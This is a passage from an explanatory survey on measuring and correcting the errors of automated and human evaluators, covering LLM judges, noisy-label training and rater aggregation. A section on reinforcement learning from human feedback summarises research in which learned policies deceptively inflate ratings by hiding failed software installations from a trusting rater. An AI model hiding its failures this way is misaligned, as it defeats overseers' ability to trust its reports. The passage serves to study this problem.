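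They also tried both methods on Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three rivals. Each comparison had between 414 and 494 votes, a tenth of which they used as labels, and the two judges had J values from 0.14 to 0.46. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 90% intervals from Rogan-Gladen were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which is nearly useless, while those from PPI++ were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. However, about 45 votes with no judge would give an interval roughly 0.24 wide, so PPI++ mainly protected the estimate from judges that provided little information.

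PPI considerably weakens the case for A. With 200 labelled outputs and PPI++, B would give a standard error of 1.8 to 1.9 points, compared with A's 2.7, regardless of how B's mistakes split between false positives and false negatives. If the team can label a random sample of the outputs it wants to measure, it should use the more accurate evaluator, and it doesn't have to measure that evaluator's error rates first.

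The advantage disappears if the labelled outputs come from a different system. Suppose they come from an older system that was right half the time. A's errors cancel out on that system, so the average gap is zero, and PPI leaves A's figure for the new system at 62%. Rogan-Gladen still returns 70%, because it uses A's error rates rather than the average gap. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where the system under test was right 50% of the time and the share of correct outputs in the labelled sample ranged from 25% to 75%. PPI was biased whenever the two rates differed, but Rogan-Gladen was not.

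An evaluator whose error rates are known can be used to assess a new system without new labels, provided those rates are the same for the new system as for the old. If they differ, reusing one set of rates for several models can give badly wrong estimates.

Neither method helps much when J is close to zero. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges grade two models' answers to biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. One judge had an estimated J of 0.09 on answers from the first model, Gemma 3, which was actually 4.8 points more accurate than the second. The judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 3 12.7 points behind. Rogan-Gladen, using the judge's error rates measured separately for each model, gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. PPI++ got the direction right but estimated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval of 6 to 24 did not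 include the true lead. Fiedler recommends checking J before choosing a formula, and making a weaker claim if J is low.

### How many labels an evaluator can save

Dorner and colleagues show that the correlation between an evaluator's verdicts and the truth limits how many labels the evaluator can save. If the correlation is ρ, the best method of this kind makes each label worth as much as 1/(1 − ρ²) labels without an evaluator. In the running example, this is about 1.5 for A and about 3 for B.

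B's figure is high because B is right more often than the system it judges. Dorner and colleagues prove that when a judge is no more accurate than the model under test, it reduces the number of labels needed by at most a factor of two, even with unlimited verdicts. Suppose B stays 92% accurate and the next system is also right 92% of the time. If all of B's mistakes are false acceptances, B accepts everything and its verdicts are worthless. If half are false acceptances and half are false rejections, each label is worth about 1.3 labels without B, and if all are false rejections, about 1.8. B's unknown error pattern therefore matters much more for a strong system than for a weak one.

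In the experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and MT-Bench, a test of conversation, savings above a factor of two were rare and appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones. Developers usually most want to measure the most capable systems cheaply, but no better judge is available for those systems.

The limit applies to a team that has to learn the evaluator's bias from labels on the system being measured. A team that already knows the error rates could, in principle, keep reducing the error in its estimate by collecting verdicts alone. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between these two positions the oracle gap. The paper covers certification, which means testing whether a system's failure rate is below a set threshold. In a comparison with 100 human labels and 10,000 verdicts, every practical method detected safe systems less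 reliably than the same test with exactly known error rates.

Suppose a system must be right at least 75% of the time, and the team accepts a 5% risk of certifying one that isn't. A accepts 65% of the outputs of a system that is right exactly 75% of the time, so the team must set the pass mark somewhat above 65% to allow for chance. With 10,000 verdicts and exactly known rates, a system that is right 76% of the time has an even chance of passing. If the team instead estimates the rates from 200 labelled items, a system has to be right 83% of the time to have the same chance. The test remains safe if the team allows for its uncertainty about A's rates, but many acceptable systems will fail.

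### When the team knows only bounds

A team may know an evaluator's error rates only within a range. Suppose it knows that A accepts between 75% and 85% of correct outputs and between 15% and 25% of wrong ones. Correcting A's 62% with the extreme values gives a true rate anywhere from 62% to 78%. With each error rate uncertain by five points either way, A's corrected figure is as uncertain as B's raw one.

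*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) builds such bounds into the estimate. It looks for the combination of true rate and error rates that best fits all the labels and verdicts, with the error rates restricted to set intervals. The intervals come from the labelled sample, so they are wide when labels are few. This method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. Setting separate bounds for outputs on which the judge was more or less confident lowered it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. The second result suggests that knowing where a judge errs is more useful than having a tighter range for its average error rate.

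If the bounds are wrong, the estimate has a bias that more data won't remove. The size of the bias also depends on which error rate is wrong. When 5% of outputs are failures, a small mistake about how often the judge flags good outputs distorts the estimated failure rate 19 times as much as an equal mistake about how often it catches bad ones, because there are 19 times as many good outputs.

Sometimes one of the two rates is easy to get. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) estimates how many research papers language models wrote between 2023 and 2025. It measures the detector's false-alarm rate on papers from 2020 to 2022, assuming that people wrote all of them. It has no comparable set for missed cases and assumes that the detector misses nothing. This assumption can only make the corrected figure too low, so the result is still useful as a lower bound. For example, if a detector flags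 10% of papers and has a 2% false-alarm rate, the corrected share is about 8% if it misses nothing and about 17% if it misses half of the model-written papers.

### What a corrected average leaves out

Correcting for A's error rates fixes the average over many outputs but doesn't make any single verdict more reliable. An output that A accepts still has a 90% chance of being correct, and one that A rejects still has a 37% chance, so the correction doesn't help a team that needs to decide which outputs to let through.

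The Rogan-Gladen correction also works only if the evaluator's verdicts vary with the truth. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) audited an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic gate meant to flag faulty conversations flagged none in one batch of 100, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. A gate that never flags anything has a J of zero, and the formula then divides zero by zero. The gate had caught 2 of 9 recurring problems in another batch, but if that 22% is used as its detection rate, the formula returns a defect rate of zero or less. The gate's report of no failures was compatible with almost any number of defects.

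The judge, a language model, had flagged many of the problems, writing a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 concerned the order confirmation or the contents of the cart, but the scoring form had no category for such faults, and the judge filed 113 of them under "brand voice". The gate did not use the scores and responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks. The team would have learned far more by connecting the judge's notes to the gate than by applying any statistical correction.

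Zhang and colleagues also estimate that if a gate that catches about a fifth of defects reports a defect rate of 10%, the true rate would be between 29% and 56%, depending on how often the gate raises false alarms. They treat this as an order of magnitude only, because nobody had measured the false alarms and the detection rate counts recurring problems, not conversations. The test conversations also contained an unusually large share of the complicated orders that the gate handles worst. These reservations don't affect the batch with no flags, where the only evidence about the defect rate came from the people who read the conversations.

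## Training a model on feedback whose errors are known

A team that only wants a total can correct for A's errors after collecting all the verdicts. In training, each verdict changes the model, so the correction has to be part of the training objective. Suppose the team uses A's verdicts as labels to train a classifier, a model that reads an output and estimates the probability that it is correct. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce its loss, which is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gave the label. The lower that probability, the higher the loss. Since A wrongly rejects a fifth of correct outputs, this loss will often penalize the classifier for rating a correct output as likely to be correct.

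### Correcting the loss

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how a team that knows both error rates can make these penalties cancel on average. When A accepts an output, the team replaces the ordinary loss with

[(1 − false-positive rate) × loss if correct − false-rejection rate × loss if wrong] / J,

and when A rejects one, with

[true-positive rate × loss if wrong − false-positive rate × loss if correct] / J.

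At A's rates, this comes to 1.33 times the loss for the verdict A gave, minus 0.33 times the loss for the opposite verdict.

*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) extended the idea to any number of classes. It puts the error rates in a matrix T, with a row for each true class and a column for each label. For A, the rows are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). The paper's backward correction multiplies the losses by the inverse of T. *Learning from Noisy Labels with No Change to the Training Process* points out that this is the same as the unbiased loss above.

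The forward correction applies A's errors to the classifier's prediction instead. If the classifier gives an output a 90% chance of being correct, the predicted probability that A accepts it is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9, or 74%. The loss compares A's actual verdict with that 74%, which comes from the earlier equation for the average verdict.

The table shows all three losses for a classifier that gives an output a 90% chance of being correct.

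| | Ordinary loss | Backward | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 0.11 | −0.63 | 0.30 |
| A rejects | 2.30 | 3.03 | 1.35 |
| Average if the output is correct | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Average if the output is wrong | 1.86 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

The backward averages, 0.11 and 2.30, are the losses the classifier would have had with a perfect evaluator. The forward averages don't match those losses, but with enough data the same classifier minimizes both the forward loss and the loss with a perfect evaluator. The forward loss also never goes negative and needs no matrix inversion, which may be why it usually did better than the backward loss in Patrini and colleagues' experiments.

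Like the Rogan-Gladen correction, both methods fail when J is zero. The verdicts are then uninformative, and T has no inverse because J is its determinant in the two-class case. If J is negative, the team can make it positive by reversing every verdict.

A small J also makes the corrected loss more variable. In the table, the backward correction widens the gap between the losses for acceptance and rejection from 2.20 to 3.66, a factor of 1/J. The variance therefore grows by a factor of 1/J², as it does with Rogan-Gladen. That factor is 2.8 for A and 25 for an evaluator with a J of 0.2. The main term in Natarajan and colleagues' error bound also grows in proportion to 1/J.

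### When ignoring the errors is good enough

A classifier trained on A's raw verdicts would give the wrong probabilities but mostly the right decisions. It would learn that A accepts 80% of clearly correct outputs and 20% of clearly wrong ones, and 80% is still above one half. Natarajan and colleagues work out where the raw verdicts put the dividing line. A classifier that has learned them perfectly calls an output correct when its true probability of being correct exceeds

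(0.5 − false-positive rate) / J.

For A this is 0.3/0.6, or 50%, as it should be. When the two error rates are equal, the team doesn't need to know them to get the decisions right.

The line moves when the two error rates are unequal. An evaluator that wrongly rejects 35% of correct outputs and wrongly accepts 5% of wrong ones also has a J of 0.6, but its line is at 75%. B's line would be at 32% if all its mistakes are false acceptances and at 56% if all are false rejections. Not knowing how B's mistakes divide therefore matters only for outputs whose correctness is uncertain even to a reader who has learned everything possible from the data. If the correctness of most outputs is clear from their content, B's raw verdicts are good training labels however its mistakes divide.

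This conclusion holds only if B's errors are fairly rare. An evaluator that rejects 60% of correct outputs and accepts no wrong ones has a J of 0.4, but a classifier trained on its raw verdicts would reject everything. Correcting this requires the error rates. Patrini and colleagues tested comparable cases by changing the labels of certain image classes to those of similar classes, such as cat to dog. The entries below are the percentages of test images classified correctly by a network trained with the forward correction.

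| Images | No flips | 20% flipped, uncorrected | 20%, known rates | 60% flipped, uncorrected | 60%, known rates | 60%, estimated rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 97.9 | 97.5 | 97.7 | 53.0 | 97.3 | 64.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 90.1 | 89.0 | 89.9 | 53.6 | 87.6 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds) | 68.5 | 63.5 | 68.1 | 17.1 | 68.4 | 15.9 |

This is strong evidence that known errors can be corrected, and the last column shows how much the correction depends on knowing them accurately. But at A's error rate of 20%, correction gained less than a point on the two easier tasks and about five on the hardest.

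The researchers had also created these errors themselves, so the errors depended only on the true class. Patrini and colleagues call this an approximation of real mistakes, useful where non-experts confuse two similar categories regardless of the particular picture. They also tried Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs with naturally occurring label errors. They measured the error rates on 50,000 images that had both a noisy label and a verified one. The forward correction raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8%. Training on the 50,000 verified labels alone gave 75.2%, so on this task, at least, the verified labels were more useful as training data than for measuring the error rates. Starting from the corrected model and then training on the verified labels gave 80.4%. They did not run this last experiment from an uncorrected model, so it is unknown how much the correction contributed.

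### Exact rates do not stop a network from memorizing

Researchers have usually blamed loss correction's disappointing results on the difficulty of estimating the matrix T. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation by giving the forward correction the exact T. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy rose early in training, then fell until it was no better than without correction.

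This happens because a large network can memorize individual labels. If A accepts an output, the forward loss is −log(0.2 + 0.6p), where p is the classifier's probability that the output is correct, and the loss is lowest when p is 1. If A rejects the output, the loss is lowest when p is 0. A network flexible enough to treat each item separately can therefore minimize the corrected loss by agreeing with A every time, just as it would minimize the ordinary loss. The correction works only if the network has to give similar outputs similar probabilities, so that A's errors average out. In Feng and colleagues' idealized model of complete memorization, a classifier trained on A would be right at most 80% of the time, the same as A. They prove that corrected and uncorrected training end at the same accuracy when the flip rates are symmetric. For accept-or-reject verdicts, the same reasoning holds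 at any positive J, because A is then more likely to accept a correct output than a wrong one.

Knowing the error rates can still help a team notice the problem. *Label Noise: Correcting the Forward-Correction* (2023) proposes keeping the training loss from falling below a bound, because noisy labels imply a minimum achievable loss. With A's error rates, even a perfect classifier would have an average forward loss of at least 0.50 on new outputs. If the training loss falls below that, the classifier has begun to memorize A's mistakes.

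Making memorization harder also works. Feng and colleagues combined the forward correction with a pretrained network and Mixup, a technique that trains on blends of pairs of examples. With 20% of CIFAR-10 labels randomly changed, accuracy rose from 86.8% with ordinary training to 95.6%. However, Mixup alone, which doesn't use the error rates, also reached 95.6% in their comparison table. The combination had a clear advantage only when most labels were wrong. With 90% of labels changed, it reached 68.5%, compared with 52.2% for Mixup alone. A version that kept the pretrained network fixed reached 82.5%. Some newer methods also use the matrix to repair the labels. The method in *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) trains with a forward correction, then blends the model's predictions with the observed labels.

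No correction restores the information that errors destroy. If an output is equally likely to be correct or wrong, a perfect verdict carries one bit of information and a verdict from A carries about 0.28 bits. A verdict from B carries about 0.60 bits if B errs equally often on correct and wrong outputs. Feng and colleagues found that accuracy improved steadily as they increased the number of labels per image from one to ten. Adding labels helps only if the errors vary from one label to the next. Ten raters may make different errors, but a rule-based checker run ten times on the same answer gives the same verdict each time.

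### Errors that depend on the item

The corrections above use average error rates for each true class, but A's errors may be concentrated in one kind of output. Suppose A is wrong 60% of the time on a fifth of outputs, perhaps those in an unusual format, and 10% of the time on the rest. Its overall error rate is still 20%, but it accepts only 40% of the correct outputs in that fifth. With the average rates, the forward correction solves 0.2 + 0.6p = 0.4 and gives these correct outputs a 33% chance of being correct. If the classifier can recognize the format, it learns to label correct outputs in that format incorrect and incorrect ones correct. It ends up right on 80% of all outputs, no matter how many verdicts the team collects.

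Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, prove that this kind of loss is largely unavoidable for a learner that has only the noisy labels. They define the relative signal strength of an item, which for two classes is

(probability that the label is "correct" − 0.5) / (true probability that the item is correct − 0.5),

or zero if the ratio is negative. Where it is positive, the more common label is the right one and enough data will reveal it. Where it is zero, the labels point the wrong way. If such items make up a fifth of the total, then in the worst case any method loses at least 10 percentage points of accuracy compared with the best possible classifier. A method that ignores the noise entirely loses at most 20 points, plus an amount that shrinks with more data. The simplest approach is therefore close to the best that any method can guarantee.

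The limit doesn't apply to a team with outside knowledge of where A goes wrong. If the team in the example knew that A is usually wrong on the unusual format, it could reverse or discard those verdicts. This more detailed knowledge, not the two average rates, gives a characterized evaluator a real advantage in training. But the team can't expect to get it from the verdicts. Feng and colleagues say that identifying item-dependent noise is generally ill-posed without strong assumptions.

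Zhu and colleagues studied CIFAR-10N, an image dataset labeled by human annotators. In its worst set, 40% of the labels are wrong, but they estimated that errors reversed the majority on at most 4% of the images. A simple classifier that ignored the noise and used features from a large pretrained image model reached 95.7% accuracy on this set, compared with 96.3% for the best specialized method on the public leaderboard. On the harder CIFAR-100N, the simple classifier reached 83.2%, compared with 73.8% for the best specialized method, though some of that lead is probably due to the pretrained features.

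For a team choosing between A and B, these results mostly favor B. Average error rates matter little at the level of error either evaluator is likely to have, and B's verdicts carry more information. The case for A is strong only if the team knows which kinds of output A gets wrong, or if B may be wrong more often than right on some recognizable kind. (Corrections inside reinforcement learning raise further problems, because the model changes the mix of outputs that the evaluator sees.)

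### When a known bias is an advantage

A classifier learns about facts that someone could in principle check. Developers also train AI systems on people's choices to learn what people want, but people choose imperfectly. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) asked how much this hurts a system's ability to infer a person's goals from their behavior.

The experiments used simulated people because nobody can assign a real person a particular bias or look up that person's true goals. Each of the 20 random environments had 10 states and two actions per state, and each action led by chance to one of two next states. Three states gave rewards, each with four possible values, which made 64 candidate reward functions. A planning program that knew the true rewards simulated the person. It chose actions either rationally or with one of eight distortions, such as random noise, optimism,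 shortsightedness and overestimating one's control over events. The learner observed up to 30 steps and used Bayes' rule to update its probability for each candidate.

When the learner knew the planner's bias exactly, every kind of bias except a model of loss aversion had at least one setting at which the learner could infer more from the biased behavior than from perfectly rational behavior. With each bias at its best setting, optimism helped most. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

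The explanation lies in mutual information, which measures how much observing the behavior reduces uncertainty about the rewards:

information gained = uncertainty beforehand − average uncertainty after seeing the behavior.

If a person would act the same way under every candidate reward function, the learner can't tell from their behavior which one is correct, however sensible that behavior is. In one of the paper's small grid worlds, a rational planner always makes a detour to the larger of two rewards. A shortsighted planner takes the nearer, smaller reward if it is worth anything, so its path shows whether the smaller reward is zero. In a driving simulation with four possible reward settings, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four and revealed almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead showed two distinct behaviors, which gave the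 learner about one of the two bits it needed to identify the setting.

Random noise can help for a similar reason. A person who always picks the better of two options reveals only which one is better. Suppose instead that the probability of picking the better option rises with its advantage, following the logistic curve that most preference-learning systems assume. The person then picks the better option 73% of the time when its advantage is 1 unit, and 95% of the time when it is 3 units. Over many choices, the frequency of mistakes reveals the size of the advantage.

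Biased behavior can reveal more about what someone wants than rational behavior does, because rational behavior is only an indirect sign of it. This does not contradict the finding that an erroneous label never carries more information than a correct one. A correct label is the fact the classifier is being trained to predict, so errors can only make it less informative.

The advantage depends on the learner having the right model. Chan and colleagues also tested a learner that treated every biased planner as rational with some random noise. It would often have done better to ignore the behavior and keep its initial beliefs. For example, it would take a shortsighted planner's trip to the nearby reward as evidence that the distant reward was not much better, when the planner had not looked that far ahead. The harm from using the wrong model was much larger than the differences between biases.

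The learner did not need a perfect model to avoid this harm. When it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, it often did much better than when it assumed random noise. It also did better when it modeled one form of shortsightedness as another. But Chan and colleagues say that the learner still needs a precise model to do better with a biased person than with a rational one. A team that roughly knows its human evaluator's bias is therefore safer than one that wrongly assumes the errors are random, but not necessarily better off than one with an unbiased evaluator.

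### Where the model of the person would come from

In the simulations, the experimenters gave the learner the model of the bias. A team working with real people would have to find that model, and could not do so from the people's choices alone. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 result by Mindermann and Armstrong that a learner cannot recover both a person's values and the person's way of choosing without further assumptions. For example, a rater who always picks the longer of two answers may like long answers and choose well, or she may care about accuracy and mistake length for a sign of it. In principle, she may even like short answers and always choose the opposite of what she wants. All three explanations predict the same choices, so more choices won't distinguish them.

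For factual questions, an answer key shows whether the rater's choices match the truth, but there is no such key for what she values. Asking her doesn't fully solve the problem, because biases may also affect what people report about their own goals, as Chan and colleagues note. The premise that known errors can be corrected is therefore least useful where the evaluator's own preferences are the standard.

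Lang and colleagues study a more tractable kind of error, in which the rater has sound preferences but sees only part of what happened. For example, an AI agent might install software in the background while the rater reads only a log, so she rates the agent on what she believes happened. They study this error in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where raters compare pairs of outputs, a reward function is fitted to their choices, and a model, called the policy, learns to earn high reward. If the reward function is fitted as if the rater saw everything, it will reward whatever looks good to her.

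Lang and colleagues prove that if each course of events always produces the same observations, a wrong policy learned this way has at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, the policy makes the rater overestimate its results more than the truly best policy would. In overjustification, it gives up real value to keep her from underestimating its results. In their examples, the agent hid failed installations from a trusting rater and produced needlessly detailed logs for a skeptical one.

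If the team knows exactly what the rater believes after each observation, it can assign her rating to the events she believed had occurred instead of those that did. But some ambiguity may remain. If two different outcomes produce the same log and she considers them equally likely, her rating reflects only the average of their values. Values of 10 and 10 would lead to the same rating as values of 20 and 0, but a policy trained on the second pair would pursue the first outcome at the expense of the second. Knowing her beliefs can't resolve this, because her feedback doesn't distinguish the two outcomes. On that distinction, it is as uninformative as an evaluator with a J of zero.

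In four small tests with simulated raters, a system that assumed the rater saw everything chose the wrong policy every time, while one that took the rater's beliefs into account found the best policy in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because some ambiguity remained. They also give an example in which a reward function that fits the feedback perfectly leads to a worse policy than the uncorrected method.

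They prove that when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred values. This supports Chan and colleagues' finding that an approximate model can help. However, the bound on mistakes in the inferred values includes a factor that can become very large when the feedback barely distinguishes some outcomes, much as dividing by a small J magnifies errors in a corrected loss.

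Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, try to reduce how much the team has to know. They assume that people judge behavior by a set of features, such as whether a robot grasped a ball, and that a rater's belief is an estimate of how strongly each feature is present. In an early robotics experiment they cite, raters watching a video sometimes thought a simulated hand had grasped a ball when it had not. A system that accounted for this belief could credit the raters' praise to grasping the ball rather than to what the hand actually did.

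Nobody has a list of the features a real person uses, so Lang and Forré require only a belief model that covers the true one. A covering model can represent every set of values the true model allows, along with the resulting feedback. If the covering model also leaves no ambiguity, the team can use it in place of the true one and infer the same values. Lang and Forré suggest building covering models from the internal representations of large AI models, which may already contain the features people care about.

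The proposal is theoretical, and meeting one of its two requirements makes the other harder to meet. A broader model is more likely to cover the rater's actual beliefs. But it also allows more explanations of the same feedback, so the team needs ratings of more varied observations to rule out the wrong ones.

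## Finding out an evaluator's errors

Every correction so far has relied on error rates already measured. A team can measure them directly by running the evaluator on items with an answer key and counting its mistakes. This is simple, but the number of items needed grows quickly as the team wants more detailed error rates.

### Counting against an answer key

To estimate a rate p with a 95% margin of d either way, the team needs about

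3.84 × p(1 − p) / d²

items of the relevant kind. For A's true-positive rate of 80%, that comes to 246 correct outputs for a margin of 5 points and 1,537 for a margin of 2. A's false-positive rate needs the same number of wrong outputs, which are scarcer. If 30% of outputs are wrong, the team has to check about 820 to find 246 wrong ones, or about 5,100 for a margin of 2 points. If the system is right 98% of the time, even the 5-point margin takes 12,300.

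Many reference sets are much smaller. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) lists three that researchers use to compare judges with people: MT-Bench, with 80 prompts; Topical-Chat, with 360 dialogue responses; and SummEval, with 1,600 news summaries. With a set of 80 outputs, 24 of them wrong, the margin of error on A's false-positive rate would be 16 points.

These numbers are for a single pair of rates. A team that wants both rates for each of ten equally common topics, with a margin of 5 points, needs about 8,200 items, or about 33,000 if it also separates four answer formats. Large concentrations of error take fewer items to find. In the earlier example, where A is wrong on 60% of outputs in an unusual format and on 10% of the rest, twenty items of each kind would usually reveal the difference. But the team has to think of sorting the items by format, and the more properties it tries, the more likely it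 is to find a pattern that is due only to chance.

Rare failures take the most data to rule out. If an evaluator makes no mistakes on n items, the team can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/n. To show that a gate accepts fewer than one in 1,000 wrong outputs, the team therefore has to test it on about 3,000 wrong outputs and find that it rejects them all. If only 2% of outputs are wrong, a random sample would need about 150,000 outputs to include that many wrong ones. A team can reduce this number by choosing which outputs to check, as the later section on auditing discusses.

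Finding out which of two evaluators is more accurate takes much less work than learning what kinds of errors each one makes. If A is right 80% of the time, B is right 92% of the time and their errors are unrelated, about 150 items with known answers will usually show that B is better. Where such items exist, a team can settle most of its doubt about the 92% figure long before it knows either evaluator's error pattern in detail.

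### Estimating errors without a key

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate raters' error rates when nobody knows the right answers, using the pattern of agreement among raters who judge the same items. Dawid and Skene were working on patient records, where several clinicians may record the same facts differently.

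Estimating raters' error rates without knowing the correct answers requires at least three raters. Walter and Irwig (1988) explain why in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* by comparing the number of unknowns with the amount of data. For yes-or-no verdicts, each rater has two unknown error rates, and the true share of positive items is also unknown, so R raters give 2R + 1 unknowns. Their verdicts can form 2^R patterns. Counting the items in each pattern gives 2^R − 1 separate pieces of data, because the last count follows from the total. Two raters therefore give three pieces of data for five unknowns, while three raters give seven pieces of data for seven unknowns.

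Walter and Irwig illustrate the calculation with three experienced readers who examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the membrane around the lungs.

1. Guess the truths. Taking the majority verdict for each man gives 76 men with thickening and 1,616 without.
2. Estimate each reader's errors as if those guesses were an answer key. Reader 2 missed 19 of the 76 cases (25%) and wrongly flagged 59 of the other men (3.7%). Reader 1 missed 14.5% and wrongly flagged 1.4%, and reader 3 missed 15.8% and wrongly flagged 1.3%.
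3. Re-estimate the truths from those rates. Take the men whom only reader 1 flagged. The chance that a man has thickening and gets these three verdicts is 4.5% × 85.5% × 25% × 15.8%, or 0.15%. The chance that he doesn't have it and gets them is 95.5% × 1.4% × 96.3% × 98.7%, or 1.29%. He therefore has thickening with a probability of 0.15/(0.15 + 1.29), about 10%.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting each man as a fraction of a case, until the numbers stop changing.

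| Who saw thickening | Men | First guess | After one round | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,513 | 0% | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| Reader 1 only | 23 | 0% | 10% | 27% |
| Reader 2 only | 59 | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| Reader 3 only | 21 | 0% | 10% | 27% |
| Readers 1 and 2 | 12 | 100% | 90% | 95% |
| Readers 1 and 3 | 19 | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Readers 2 and 3 | 11 | 100% | 90% | 95% |
| All three | 34 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

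In the final estimates, 5.4% of the men have thickening and the three readers miss 23.5%, 35.6% and 25.1% of cases. The first guesses for these miss rates were much lower because they were based on the majority verdict, which is wrong when most readers miss a case.

Without an answer key, the estimates of the three miss rates are less precise. Their standard errors are 11, 17 and 12 points, so reader 2's true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 69%. With a key for the same X-rays, the standard errors would have been 4 to 5 points, so not having one reduced precision as much as discarding at least five sixths of the data would have.

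### What makes the answer unique

Any solution has a mirror image that fits the verdicts equally well, in which every healthy man is ill, every ill man is healthy, and the readers are nearly always wrong. The user therefore has to choose between the two. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the method to panels of model judges, picks the one that agrees better with the majority vote. With three raters, the method also works only if each rater does better or worse than chance, since a rater whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth adds unknowns without helping to find them.

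The most important condition is that the raters' errors are independent given the truth. Among men who have thickening, for example, reader 1 must be no more likely to miss a case that reader 3 missed than one that reader 3 caught. This independence justifies multiplying the readers' rates in step 3. In the basic model, each reader's error rates are also the same for every man, however clear or blurred his X-ray.

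Later versions relax some of these conditions or need less data. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2020) describes one version that treats raters as members of a group with similar error rates, and another that gives all raters the same rates. The paper also notes that the original procedure often returns implausible error rates of exactly 0 or 1. Its software avoids this by starting from a weak assumption that raters are right 60% of the time. A model called GLAD adds a difficulty for each item, so that two raters may both fail on a hard item without sharing a particular bias.

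Ahn adapts the approach to judges that score on a scale. Dawid and Skene's method needs a table of 25 entries for each judge on a five-point scale, while Ahn's needs five numbers. On all 1,600 SummEval summaries, a five-judge panel's combined scores correlated with human ratings about equally well under the two methods (0.555 and 0.556), compared with 0.521 for a plain average. On samples of 50 summaries, the correlation was 0.550 for Ahn's method, 0.529 for Dawid and Skene's, and 0.526 for the average. Ahn's estimates of each judge's reliability also tracked how well that judge agreed with people, so a panel's scores can provide some information about its members without an answer key.

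### When agreement looks like accuracy

Suppose half of all outputs are correct and three judges assess them. Judges 1 and 2 are right 80% of the time and always make the same mistakes. Judge 3 is right 90% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to theirs. Judges 1 and 2 therefore always agree with each other, and judge 3 agrees with them on 74% of outputs (72% where all are right and 2% where all are wrong). Dawid and Skene's method would then estimate that judges 1 and 2 are right 100% of the time and judge 3 only 74%, which ranks the best judge last. These estimates reproduce the verdicts exactly, so no test on the same verdicts could reveal the mistake.

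Walter and Irwig warn that shared errors make error rates look too low, and that a reader may have high estimated rates only because they don't share the others' mistakes. Reader 2 in their example could be such a case. With four or more readers, enough data are left over to test whether the readers' errors are independent, but Walter and Irwig say the test may have little power. If a team is choosing between A and B, and A resembles the evaluators it already uses, A's agreement with them would make A look better than it is and B look worse.

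*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) shows that, without assuming independence, a panel's votes are compatible with any true share of positive items from 0% to 100%, because the votes could always be unrelated to the truth. The range stays the same even if we assume that positive items get at least as many positive votes as negative items do, but measured error rates from outside the panel narrow it.

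Evaluators' errors can be far from independent. In one test, three language models classified 1,000 texts as toxic or not, and experts had determined the correct labels. The models missed 20.5%, 33.8% and 65.5% of the toxic texts. If their errors had been independent, all three would have missed 4.5% of the toxic texts, but all three missed 14.2%. All three also wrongly flagged 4.3% of the harmless texts, about sixteen times the 0.27% expected if their errors were independent.

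Some methods try to model the dependence between judges. *CARE* shows that ignoring hidden influences on several judges biases the weight each judge receives. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that methods which assume independence can keep making a constant share of errors however many judges the team adds, even if each is better than chance. Its alternative estimates how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote together, separately for positive and negative items. With six judges and no labels for fitting, this method was more accurate than a weighted vote, scoring 0.90 against 0.82 on relevance, 0.79 against 0.72 on toxicity and 0.68 against 0.61 on summaries. These gains are substantial, but the difficulty that Chen, Rambachan and Tamer identify remains, because the method replaces independence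 with another assumption about how errors are related, and the team needs labels to check that assumption.

### Nine judges, about two votes

The clearest measurement of shared mistakes among model judges comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine language models from seven developers each decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. There were 1,000 items, and the reference answer for each was the majority verdict of 100 human annotators. Kohli converted the average correlation between the judges' errors into a number of effective votes, using a formula from survey sampling:

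effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation).

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise that number above about 2.6.

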